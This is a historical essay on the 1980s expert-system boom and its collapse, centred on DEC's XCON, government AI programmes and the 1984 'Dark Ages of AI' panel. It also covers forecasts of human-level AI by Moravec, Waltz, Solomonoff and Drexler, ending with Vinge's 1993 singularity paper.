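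In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott reports that after corrections the program configured all 50 orders correctly, but this was a weaker test than new orders would have been, since these were the orders that had exposed the errors. Still, DEC was confident enough to put the program into regular use in January 1980.

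The task suited the method unusually well. Each rule could lead to about three others on average, and a typical order took about 800 steps, so a program that had to try the alternatives would have run into the same explosion of possibilities that limited SHRDLU. McDermott could mostly avoid searching because the conditions in the rules were nearly always enough to pick out a step that would never need undoing. The one exception was the sequence of modules on one of the machine's data channels, where the program sometimes tried several arrangements. Few problems in medicine or warfare can be solved with so little searching, so XCON's success was weak evidence that the method would work on them.

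XCON kept growing after DEC took it over. According to Polit, it had about 750 rules on delivery, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the time he was writing in the mid-1980s. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, or roughly 60 a week. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, including XCON. Haigh takes this number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of the company's team.

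The usual figure for the savings also comes from DEC. Haigh reports the company's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, and University of Auckland course notes say that DEC "asserted" similar savings from avoiding errors in orders. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone. The second system may explain the difference, or the figures may be for different years.

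Even if the lower figure is closer to the truth, XCON probably paid for itself. At $150,000 each, a generous allowance for the 1980s, 59 people would have cost just under $9 million a year. DEC could afford them because it sold complicated machines in large numbers. A company with a smaller problem would have needed many of the same skills but had much less to gain.

### Where the money came from

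XCON was the boom's best advertisement. According to Time, it was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology's worth. Haigh writes that almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems explained how XCON had cut months from VAX delivery times. McDermott started a company and Feigenbaum co-founded three. Peter Hart, who had worked on robots before moving to expert systems, remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week.

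Cheaper computers made expert systems practical for more customers. DEC's *Engineering Strategy Review* (1982) planned for computing prices to fall steadily each year and for clusters of personal computers to compete with the company's own shared machines. At first, serious developers of expert systems mostly used Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold them. Later, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, suppliers turned to tools for ordinary personal computers, which were supposed to let experts and users build systems themselves. The potential market was huge, with 9 million personal computers sold in the United States in 1987, according to the foreword to Feigenbaum (1988), *The Rise of the Expert Company*.

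Governments funded AI largely out of fear of Japanese competition. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort, costing more than 50 billion yen, to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, presented the project as a threat to the American economy. Japan had already overtaken the United States in making televisions and motorcycles, and Feigenbaum warned that computers would be next unless the public invested massively in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

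Feigenbaum had a commercial interest in the campaign, though he may well have believed everything he said in it. According to Polit, Japan decided to focus on AI after XCON and several academic systems had received a wave of publicity in America. If he is right about the order, American successes helped to inspire the Japanese project that frightened American politicians into funding more AI.

DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent roughly $1 billion on it over ten years. It promised Congress direct military uses and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware, which it would also fund. That assumption was risky because some failures, like our toy program's with the tape drive, couldn't be fixed by faster computers.

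Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which had about £350 million from government and industry for five years of work on advanced computing, and the European Community set up ESPRIT, a joint research scheme. In the United States, a group of computer and electronics companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to pool their research and compete with the Japanese.

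MCC housed Cyc, one of the few projects of the boom that aimed at something like general intelligence. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked everyday knowledge. He planned for people to enter this knowledge into Cyc by hand. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading.

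Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. These numbers are hard to believe for Cyc alone. With 400 people, Lenat would have had his 2,000 years of effort in five years, and more than double that by 1994, when the project left MCC to become its own company. The numbers are plausible together for a whole organisation, since $500 million over eleven years is about $114,000 a year for each of 400 researchers. MCC also did research on chip packaging, software and computer-aided design, so the figures most likely describe the whole consortium.

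Haigh calls the boom a government-funded bubble. That description fits the research laboratories, but it fits the commercial side less well, since DEC was using XCON before the Fifth Generation project or Strategic Computing existed. The companies that followed were mostly hoping to save money as DEC had.

### The "Dark Ages" panel

Many of the people profiting from the boom were worried about it. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published discussion from a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 annual conference in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale, the first author, chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott of XCON.

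Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years, and sketched a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work. The Fifth Generation would fail, and the Japanese government would immediately withdraw from computing. Every startup would fail, and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so everybody would hurriedly rename their research. Some people, he said, were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He didn't think even a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

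Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it could happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train people for them, and in many cases the staff had only read a book on the subject. The groups would produce less than their employers expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the officials who understood the research. Schank also admitted that when a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He hadn't, and he now thought that fifty years might not be enough.

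Schank cared more about the science than about the funding. Building products had become easier and better paid than research, and young people were starting to think that a doctorate meant building one more expert system. A DARPA official had complained to him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to a collapse. He said customers might misjudge what AI could do, how much training it took to build a system, how often projects succeeded, or how well the finished system would perform. In each case, he expected them to become better informed and carry on. His argument was reasonable for a manager with one troubled project, but it didn't address what would happen if many managers discovered their mistakes at the same time. When an audience member then asked for examples of successful systems besides his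 own, McDermott named three but admitted that he didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. He then described some smaller systems at DEC.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert-system tools but expected government funding to continue and probably increase. Someone reminded him that DARPA had severely cut its research on speech understanding in the late 1970s, after a five-year project seen as a failure. He put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

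B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile. He also gave the panel's best technical diagnosis. He argued that people had seen a few systems work and concluded that they needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine. But the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it, and it had never worked out which problems its methods could solve. Strategic Computing rested on much the same belief that more rules and faster machines would be enough.

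One businessman in the audience was already preparing for the bust. His company, one of the fifty largest in the country, had a four-person AI group that was trying to stop using the term "AI" and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems."

### How close the worst case came

By the end of the decade, the disaster matched Drew McDermott's earlier description closely in places, but not as exactly as Haigh concludes.

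| The worst case of 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vehicles fail to roll and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA dropped its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted towards high-performance computing, but speech recognition progressed well |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan gets out at once | The project fell short of its larger aims, but Japan kept it going for the planned ten years |
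| Every startup fails | The market for expert-system software collapsed and took most of the Lisp-machine business with it, but some firms moved to other products |
| Large companies lose interest | Few could sustain the investment, but DEC still had its 59 maintainers in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | AI declined in the United States and Britain, but funding rose in South Korea |
| Everybody renames their research | Work on neural networks continued as machine learning or pattern recognition |

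The Lisp-machine makers came closest to the worst case. Once ordinary workstations and personal computers could run Lisp and the new expert-system tools fast enough, customers had little reason to pay for a special processor. Of the two MIT companies, Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. They might have failed even if expert systems had thrived, because cheap general-purpose hardware was undercutting many kinds of specialised computer. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence about AI than Drew McDermott's list implies.

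Strategic Computing collapsed slowly and quietly, partly because of budget cuts under President Reagan and disappointing results. According to a history of the programme that Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Even the vehicle had some lasting value, since work that the programme had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

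The scenario was most clearly wrong about the Fifth Generation project, which never produced the machine that was supposed to converse in ordinary language and ruin the American computer industry. The Japanese government supported the project for the full decade, and its researchers built working parallel computers and programming languages for them. But these attracted few commercial users, and cheaper conventional machines had overtaken much of the hardware by the end. In 1992 the ministry made the software available for free.

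The scenario was also too early. Mentions of "expert systems" in English-language texts peaked in the late 1980s, when the phrase was as common as "artificial intelligence", and both fell steeply during the 1990s. By 2010, references to AI were below a third of their peak and still falling. In 1991, during the slump, the model computing curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for all students, though with only nine hours of lectures. The slump was an AI winter by the definition used earlier, because funding and interest both fell sharply in the countries that had led the boom.

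### Why expert systems disappointed

Extracting the rules was expensive. McDermott spent eight months getting XCON ready for experts to test formally, even though its problem had written manuals and clear right answers. Specialists in less tidy fields often can't say how they reach a judgement, so the engineer has to work it out. Chandrasekaran called this epistemic analysis. He said it was hard to teach, that some people could build extremely interesting systems with the same tools others failed with, and that AI would get the blame for those failures. The shortage of people who could do this analysis drove up wages.

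Once finished, a system started to go out of date. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost. DEC's first maintenance group was mostly engineers with no AI expertise, and nobody in it knew XCON's programming language. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, solely to train people to support its systems.

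XCON became harder to maintain as it grew, because rules that are correct on their own can still interfere with each other. A program with 772 rules has about 300,000 pairs that might conflict, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. McDermott had limited the problem by tying rules to particular subtasks, so most pairs could never interact, but engineers still had to know which ones could. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say the program was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC therefore designed a new rule language called RIME and began to write a successor in it.

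The toy system's trouble with the tape drive illustrates brittleness. An expert system can perform as well as a specialist on cases its rules cover, but beyond them its performance drops abruptly, often with no sign that anything is wrong. A human editor who had never seen a tape drive would at least have asked what it was. Lenat tried to solve the problem by adding enough common knowledge for the system to cope, but Haigh reports that building a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling the original vision.

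These systems also did not learn. XCON would repeat a mistake until an engineer changed a rule. Maintenance staff had to handle every new product and exception, so a program that automated expertise needed a department of new experts. Neural networks and other methods that learn from data later avoided much of this manual work, but the leading AI textbooks in XCON's time left neural networks out.

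Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies brought to market at about the same time. Both started as bold academic ideas, led to impressive prototypes and won their inventors Turing awards, the highest honour in computing. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, while the expert-system companies mostly didn't. A likely reason is that database customers already had the data to put in their databases, while customers who bought an expert-system tool had to fill an empty knowledge base, which was the expensive part.

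### What survived

Many expert systems did work, especially small ones. The chemical company Du Pont had about seventy in routine use in the late 1980s, and one of its executives claimed an average return of seven times the money spent. A typical system there took one person about a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. These are the company's own figures, reported in Feigenbaum's 1988 book, which favours success stories. But they are plausible, because a system that takes a month to build is also easy to repair or discard. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, few expert systems ever had thousands of rules, so XCON's maintenance problems were probably larger than most.

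Chandrasekaran pointed out that a company could benefit from starting to build an expert system even if it never finished one. While analysing part of its business for the system, the company might discover that it could summarise that part in eighteen rules. It would then have no need for the system, but he thought AI should get some of the credit.

Expert-system technology passed into ordinary software under other names. According to Software Memories, the core of an expert system is what programmers now call a rules engine. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces XCON's task, configuring products, from XCON's rules to systems based on models of the product, and then to mainstream configuration software and toolkits for customising goods. DEC also used rules from expert designers in a program that, according to LIMSWiki, generated 93% of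 the logic gates in the processor of a later VAX.

This defence is right that the programs were useful, but it doesn't justify the larger promises that the boom's promoters had made to investors and governments. Schank had drawn the distinction in 1984, when he told the panel that companies should build products derived from AI, but that AI itself meant making machines intelligent, and that the field was nowhere near a solution.

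## How near people in the 1980s thought human-level AI was

Schank's verdict conflicts with a common story that people in the 1980s thought strong AI was close. The story is partly true of journalists, promoters and the general public, but it describes researchers poorly. The few people who predicted dates for human-level AI mostly did so without relying on expert systems.

### Magazines, promoters and the public

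The best evidence that people in the 1980s thought human-level AI was near is a 1982 article in the business magazine Fortune. The writer opened by ranking genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution in importance and asking whether AI researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Muehlhauser guesses that this was an unfounded hook, because the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. He is probably right about the writer's opinion, but a magazine for executives is unlikely to have opened with a question its readers found ridiculous, so the hook is some evidence of what they were prepared to believe.

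The Japanese plans sounded just as ambitious. A Daily News article of April 1983, reproduced by the blogger rbielak in *Blast from the past*, gives the aim of the Fifth Generation project as supercomputers that can "see, listen, talk and think". The detailed goals for the 1990s were more modest. The computers would translate between languages, obey spoken commands, recognise a speaker's voice and solve complex problems. The last goal is vague, but a machine could meet the other three and still be useless at most of the intellectual work that people do.

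Feigenbaum told the same newspaper that expert systems were the future of the computer, but he acknowledged that programs able to interview an expert without human help would take many years to develop. The article also quoted Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, who thought artificial intelligence was possible "over the next couple of centuries".

How near human-level AI seemed depended largely on what people meant by words such as "reason". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the Japanese didn't have much left to do by the standards Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had evidently held twenty-five years earlier. But if "judgment", "reason" and "understanding" had their usual meanings, the reviewer thought the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim". Promoters could therefore describe expert systems in terms that investors would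 take literally, even though specialists would discount them.

Popular books went further than the promoters. The British psychologist Christopher Evans took up Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *The Mighty Micro* (1979), and the American astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) about silicon minds that would come to rival ours. Both books support the view that people in the 1980s thought human-level AI was near, since many more people read popular science than research papers. But neither man was a leading AI researcher, and Evans's book came out before DEC had put XCON into regular use, so it can't have been a product of the commercial boom.

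Some people thought human-level AI already existed. In the 1984 panel discussion published by McDermott and colleagues, Schank described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that an expert system held everything somebody knew and was "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Mitchell Waldrop, a Science journalist on the panel, had just come from a seminar on AI for people from all walks of life, most of whom made essentially no distinction between AI and computers in general.

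### What the researchers expected

The 1982 Fortune article ended with warnings. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said that when funding was scarce, researchers had locked themselves into "ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the new fad would again produce romantic expectations and then great disappointment. The writer concluded that computer thought in general would need quite a few breakthroughs and many more years to rise "above the idiot level".

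The same writer returned to the subject in 1984, when he called expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". In his article, Minsky and Schank argued that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would have to wait for new ideas. He added that some code-breaking programs from the Second World War showed more of the usual signs of intelligence than expert systems, because they could find patterns amid confusion.

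When asked in 1981 how long a truly intelligent machine might take, Minsky repeated McCarthy's joke that it might be "four to 400 years". He wasn't ruling out success as early as 1985, but it would be a strange answer from somebody who thought the goal was close.

Minsky and Schank stood to gain from saying this, because they wanted people and money for basic research and expert systems were drawing both away. But they could also have raised money by promising a general machine soon, as some of their colleagues had in the 1960s, and they didn't.

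Outsiders noticed the change too. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that AI specialists twenty years earlier had been misfits who spoke of replacing the human mind and creating a new species, but said the field was now more respectable. *Mind Games*, a hostile essay written soon after the second Fortune article, divided the field into scientists, who wanted to understand intelligence, and engineers, who dominated. The engineers also worshipped "at the church of machine intelligence, but only on Sundays", and built saleable systems "without claims to consciousness".

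Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs. He cites Crevier, who recalled that when he first read about expert systems, broad AI still seemed many years off, but a program that captured one expert's decisions suddenly seemed close. Muehlhauser's conclusion seems right for researchers and their better-informed customers. It doesn't seem to fit the property developer or the people at Waldrop's seminar, and it's hard to say how many others agreed with them because nobody surveyed the public on the question.

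### The first-step fallacy

The writer in Fortune also used the term *first-step fallacy* for the assumption, which had misled people before, that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. The method that works on the simple problem may be useless on the hard one, in which case the success doesn't show how much work is left.

The explosion of possibilities that limited SHRDLU shows how this happens. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every sequence of moves, with ten possible moves at each point. A puzzle that takes five moves has 100,000 sequences, which a computer can get through quickly. One that takes twenty moves has 10²⁰. A computer a thousand times as fast would let the program look only three moves further ahead in the same time. Solving the five-move puzzle was a real success, but extending the same method will never lead to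 a program that plans a person's day.

Expert systems mostly avoided search by using more knowledge, which led to a different obstacle. *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (Waltz, 1988) illustrates it with the rule that birds can fly, a point borrowed from McCarthy. The rule needs an exception for penguins and ostriches. It also fails if the bird is dead, if somebody has pinioned its wings or set its feet in cement, or if electric shocks have taught it not to try. Waltz saw no way to complete the list. An expert system for a narrow task can ignore most of these cases because they seldom come up, but a generally intelligent machine can't.

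The promoters' own figures show how much work remained. According to the Daily News, a knowledge engineer took about an hour to extract one usable rule from an expert, and John McDermott estimated that the United States had only 50 to 100 knowledge engineers. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), Lenat's group thought Cyc would end up with more than a hundred million statements about everyday life. At one statement an hour, a hundred engineers each working 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to write a hundred million. Everyday facts are presumably easier to write down than a specialist's rules, but even at ten an hour the job would take 50 years.

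Calling something a first-step fallacy doesn't prove that the first step leads nowhere. XCON grew from a rough first version into a system that DEC relied on for years. We can tell the cases apart by asking how much more work is needed as the problem gets larger, and for general intelligence in the 1980s the answer was discouraging.

### Moravec's curve

Hans Moravec, by then at Carnegie Mellon, avoided this difficulty by starting from the brain instead of from existing programs. His 1988 book *Mind Children* opens with his belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", as quoted by Kirkus Reviews. The book's blurb on LibraryThing gives forty years for human equivalence in machines. So he expected human-level AI around 2028 to 2038.

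These dates come from a four-step calculation of when computers would reach *hardware parity*, the point at which a computer's operations per second match some estimate of the human brain's.

1. The retina detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do much the same. Moravec estimated that a program would need a billion operations a second to keep up with a retina, which was roughly the speed of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time.
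2. He scaled this up from the retina to the whole brain, mainly by counting neurons. That multiplied the figure by 10,000, to 10 trillion operations a second.
3. For most of the century, the calculation that people could buy for a given sum had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, which means doubling every two years.
4. A factor of 10,000 takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 27 years. The Cray 2 came out in 1985, so a supercomputer should reach parity around 2012.

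The dates in the book are slightly earlier than this because the curve he drew was a bit steeper than the round figure in step 3 implies. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach parity before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

Large errors in the first two steps change the forecast date relatively little. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Moravec thought, parity comes only three or four doublings later, or about seven years. This is why exponential curves appeal to forecasters, and it is a good reason to take his hardware dates seriously even if the comparison with the retina seems crude.

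Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware parity, and Moravec had much less evidence about software. He noticed that programs could reason about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He concluded that evolution had given us enormously powerful machinery for seeing and moving, and that robots needed similar power. This is a good explanation of why playing chess turned out to be easier to automate than picking up the pieces. But a lack of the right algorithms would have made the robots just as clumsy, and in that case faster computers wouldn't have been enough.

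He expected the software to come from robotics, with abilities appearing in roughly the order they evolved in animals. In his 1991 timetable, robots have about the brainpower of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, learn from reward and punishment in the 2010s, simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and reason like people in the 2030s. Nobody had written the programs for most of these stages, so he was assuming that researchers would write them as soon as the hardware allowed.

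Moravec's earlier forecasts had put human-level AI sooner, and they were wrong. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years. In his late-1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo programme for AI, but thought that an effort like the one at the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he asked instead when ordinary falling prices would make enough computing power affordable. His dates moved later partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing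 power, but mostly because nobody was going to fund the projects that the earlier dates assumed.

John McCarthy, who had been Hans Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. This disagreement explains why Moravec gave dates and McCarthy gave "five to 500 years". The price of computing can be extrapolated from past data, but no similar trend predicts when someone will have the missing ideas.

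### Waltz's hardware and his doubts

David Waltz taught at Brandeis University and was a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, whose Connection Machine contained up to 65,536 small processors working in parallel. He too forecast that computer hardware would match the brain's processing power, and he distinguished this from human-level AI more carefully than Moravec did.

Waltz took his estimate of the brain's processing power from Jacob Schwartz, who had talked in the Daily News of human-level AI being centuries away. On Schwartz's figures, five linked Connection Machines, costing $20 million, would have one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. DARPA wanted a thousandfold increase in computing power within ten years. Waltz thought this was achievable, and that if the pace continued, $20 million would buy processing power equal to the brain's by 2012.

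Memory would take slightly longer. Schwartz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10 to the power 16 bytes. That much memory would have cost about $20 trillion, or ten times the American national debt. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the cost would fall a millionfold, to $20 million, in 30 years. Waltz therefore gave 2017 as the date for a computer with the potential to match human intelligence.

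Moravec and Waltz therefore agreed quite closely about supercomputers, but for different reasons. Moravec thought the best machines were 10,000 times too slow and improving a thousandfold every twenty years. Waltz thought they were four million times too slow and improving a thousandfold every ten. Starting from 1988, the four possible combinations give these dates for parity:

| How far the best machine falls short | A thousandfold every 10 years | A thousandfold every 20 years |
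|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times (Moravec) | 2001 | 2015 |
| 4 million times (Waltz) | 2010 | 2032 |

The diagonal, from Waltz's 2010 to Moravec's 2015, shows the dates based on each man's own figures. If they had swapped growth rates, their dates would have been 31 years apart. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because two large differences between their figures happen to cancel out.

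Waltz didn't think parity would be enough. He expected hardware to be the easiest part, and wrote that the science of the mind and the software would probably take until "well beyond 2017". He thought about five people was the best team size for writing software and that adding more wouldn't help, so a program this large would have to learn much of its own structure. The machine might then take twenty years to grow up, as people do, so a first attempt begun in 2017 with perfect software might not finish until 2037, and engineers would probably need more than one attempt. Waltz, who was about 45, thought AI would "perhaps" arrive within his lifetime.

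His employer sold parallel computers, so he had an interest in arguing that AI needed them. But telling customers that the software was nearly ready would have served that interest better.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where modern AI research began, and then worked mostly on the mathematics of learning from evidence. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) divided the field's development into milestones, with the Dartmouth workshop as Milestone A.

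| Milestone | What it requires | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that does useful work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that reads almost any English text and uses what it learns | The same |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
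| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years more |

By the estimates he thought more likely, a machine would match a person in several fields sometime between the mid-1990s and the mid-2020s. He considered Milestone B the main bottleneck, and complained that expert systems were making it worse by drawing bright graduate students into industry. There was little sign of Milestone C either. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful at other tasks, couldn't devise good rules of thumb for itself.

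Solomonoff's most original contribution was a model of what happens after Milestone E, when artificial computer scientists help to design the hardware they run on. In a simplified version, computing power per dollar takes four years to double at first. The better computers double the number of researchers, so the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, and so on. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... approaches 8 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into 8 years and computing power grows without limit as that date approaches.

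In his full model, people have to buy the artificial researchers with a steady budget. Let *c* be the size of the research community, with the human community alone counting as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. *R* is annual spending, measured by how much of a community it would buy at the starting price. Then:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper.
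- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, so computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years when *c* is 1.

The second equation gives d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Dividing by the first gives d*x*/d*c* = *Ac*/*R*, so *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2*R*. Substituting this into the first equation gives d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Once *c* is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to *c*², which is fast enough for *c* to reach infinity on a definite date.

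Solomonoff guessed that hardware equivalent to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Ten halvings over forty years would bring this down to about $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1, and his "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, in 2036. Here is how the model behaves on the way:

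| Years after the start | Size of the community | Time for computing costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | Infinite | None |

In Solomonoff's figures, spending affects the date surprisingly little. Ten times as much money shortens the wait from 11 years to under 5, and a tenth as much lengthens it to between 21 and 22 years.

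He knew that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying. His critical assumption, he said, was that the cost of computing would continue to fall. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but admitted he had only faith that others would follow. He claimed only that the community would grow a hundredfold, which he thought very likely within the 11 years.

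Even that requires computing costs to halve every two weeks by the end, and nobody can design, build and equip a new chip factory in two weeks. So the first assumption to fail is that hardware improves in proportion to the number of researchers, however many there are. There was already reason to doubt this in 1985, because computer science had grown enormously since the 1950s, and by the second equation prices should have fallen faster and faster. But Solomonoff had prices halving steadily every four years, and Waltz's figures for memory showed a faster but equally steady fall.

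The failure weakens his forecast less than one might expect. If the halving time falls to two years when the machines match the human community, and then stays there, the community still reaches a hundred times its original size, about 18 years after the start instead of 11. Milestone G moves from 2036 to about 2043, and the infinity point disappears. In this model, Milestone G is therefore still near even without runaway growth, provided that somebody has reached Milestone E.

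In a note added to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years at the rate of progress he assumed. But he thought he had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other.

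Solomonoff expected Milestone G to bring about as much new technology in a year as the previous century had, from relativity to lasers. Vinge had concluded two years earlier that people couldn't understand the world after such a change. Solomonoff was more hopeful. He thought the machines could explain their inventions and predict the results of social policies, although publishing a prediction can change what people do and make the prediction false. He wrote that people would be foolish to use a technology the machines couldn't explain.

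### Drexler's automated engineers

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, but also discusses AI. Drexler separates technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which can deal with people as another person would. The runaway in Good's argument requires only technical AI, an area in which Drexler, unlike Solomonoff, found Eurisko encouraging.

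Drexler thought that automated engineers might eventually work a million times as fast as people. At that speed, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds. But somebody would still have to build and test the designs, which is also the obvious objection to Solomonoff's model. Molecular machines would help by making prototypes very quickly, but then the forecast depends on two technologies that didn't exist, each of which is supposed to remove the other's main obstacle. Drexler's argument is more useful as an account of what might follow from automated engineering than as evidence that it was near.

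### Whether there were only three forecasts

Muehlhauser supports his conclusion with a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Only three were published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and all three are based on trends in computing power. If people in the 1980s had generally thought human-level AI was near, one might expect more forecasts from those years.

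Muehlhauser points out that the collection has gaps. Contractors for an AI safety organisation assembled it, and about 70% of the forecasts come from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. In his own reading, he found several other forecasts that should have qualified. Solomonoff's paper is a clear omission, since it gives a range of years for each milestone. Muehlhauser knew of the paper, having cited it with Salamon in 2012. Vinge's "soon" can't be counted with the others because it has no date, although he certainly believed human-level AI was near.

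A collection of dated forecasts will also over-represent people who think hardware is the obstacle. Someone who agreed with McCarthy that the field needed new ideas had no way to calculate a date, and might have published nothing even if he privately expected success within fifteen years. We can't estimate from the three forecasts how many such people there were. Muehlhauser's quotations from Winston, Minsky and Schank are better evidence on that question than his count.

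If anything, Solomonoff's doubts strengthen the conclusion about expert systems. He suspected that these systems imitated only the conscious part of the mind, and that if the unconscious part worked differently, the Japanese plan to combine many of them in one fast computer would have serious limitations. Waltz saw no way to extend traditional AI methods to humanlike intelligence. Moravec made the same complaint as Solomonoff in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), calling it a "giant mistake" to expect full intelligence from skimming off the conscious surface of human thought.

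The companies selling expert systems had working programs but no good argument that they would lead to general intelligence. Hardware forecasters based their dates on when computers would be powerful enough, although they had no program to run on those computers. Their dates did not depend on expert systems, so the collapse of that market gave them little reason to change their minds. In 1991, with the slump well under way, Moravec listed expert systems among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s and still expected robots to reason like people by 2040.

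## Vinge's 1993 paper and its first critics

Ten years after his *Omni* column, Vinge expanded its five central sentences into a full argument with dates. He presented it in March 1993, after the market for expert systems had collapsed, at an Ohio symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Moravec was also a keynote speaker. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium was meant to encourage the interdisciplinary thinking needed to explore space over the next thousand years. Vinge argued that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

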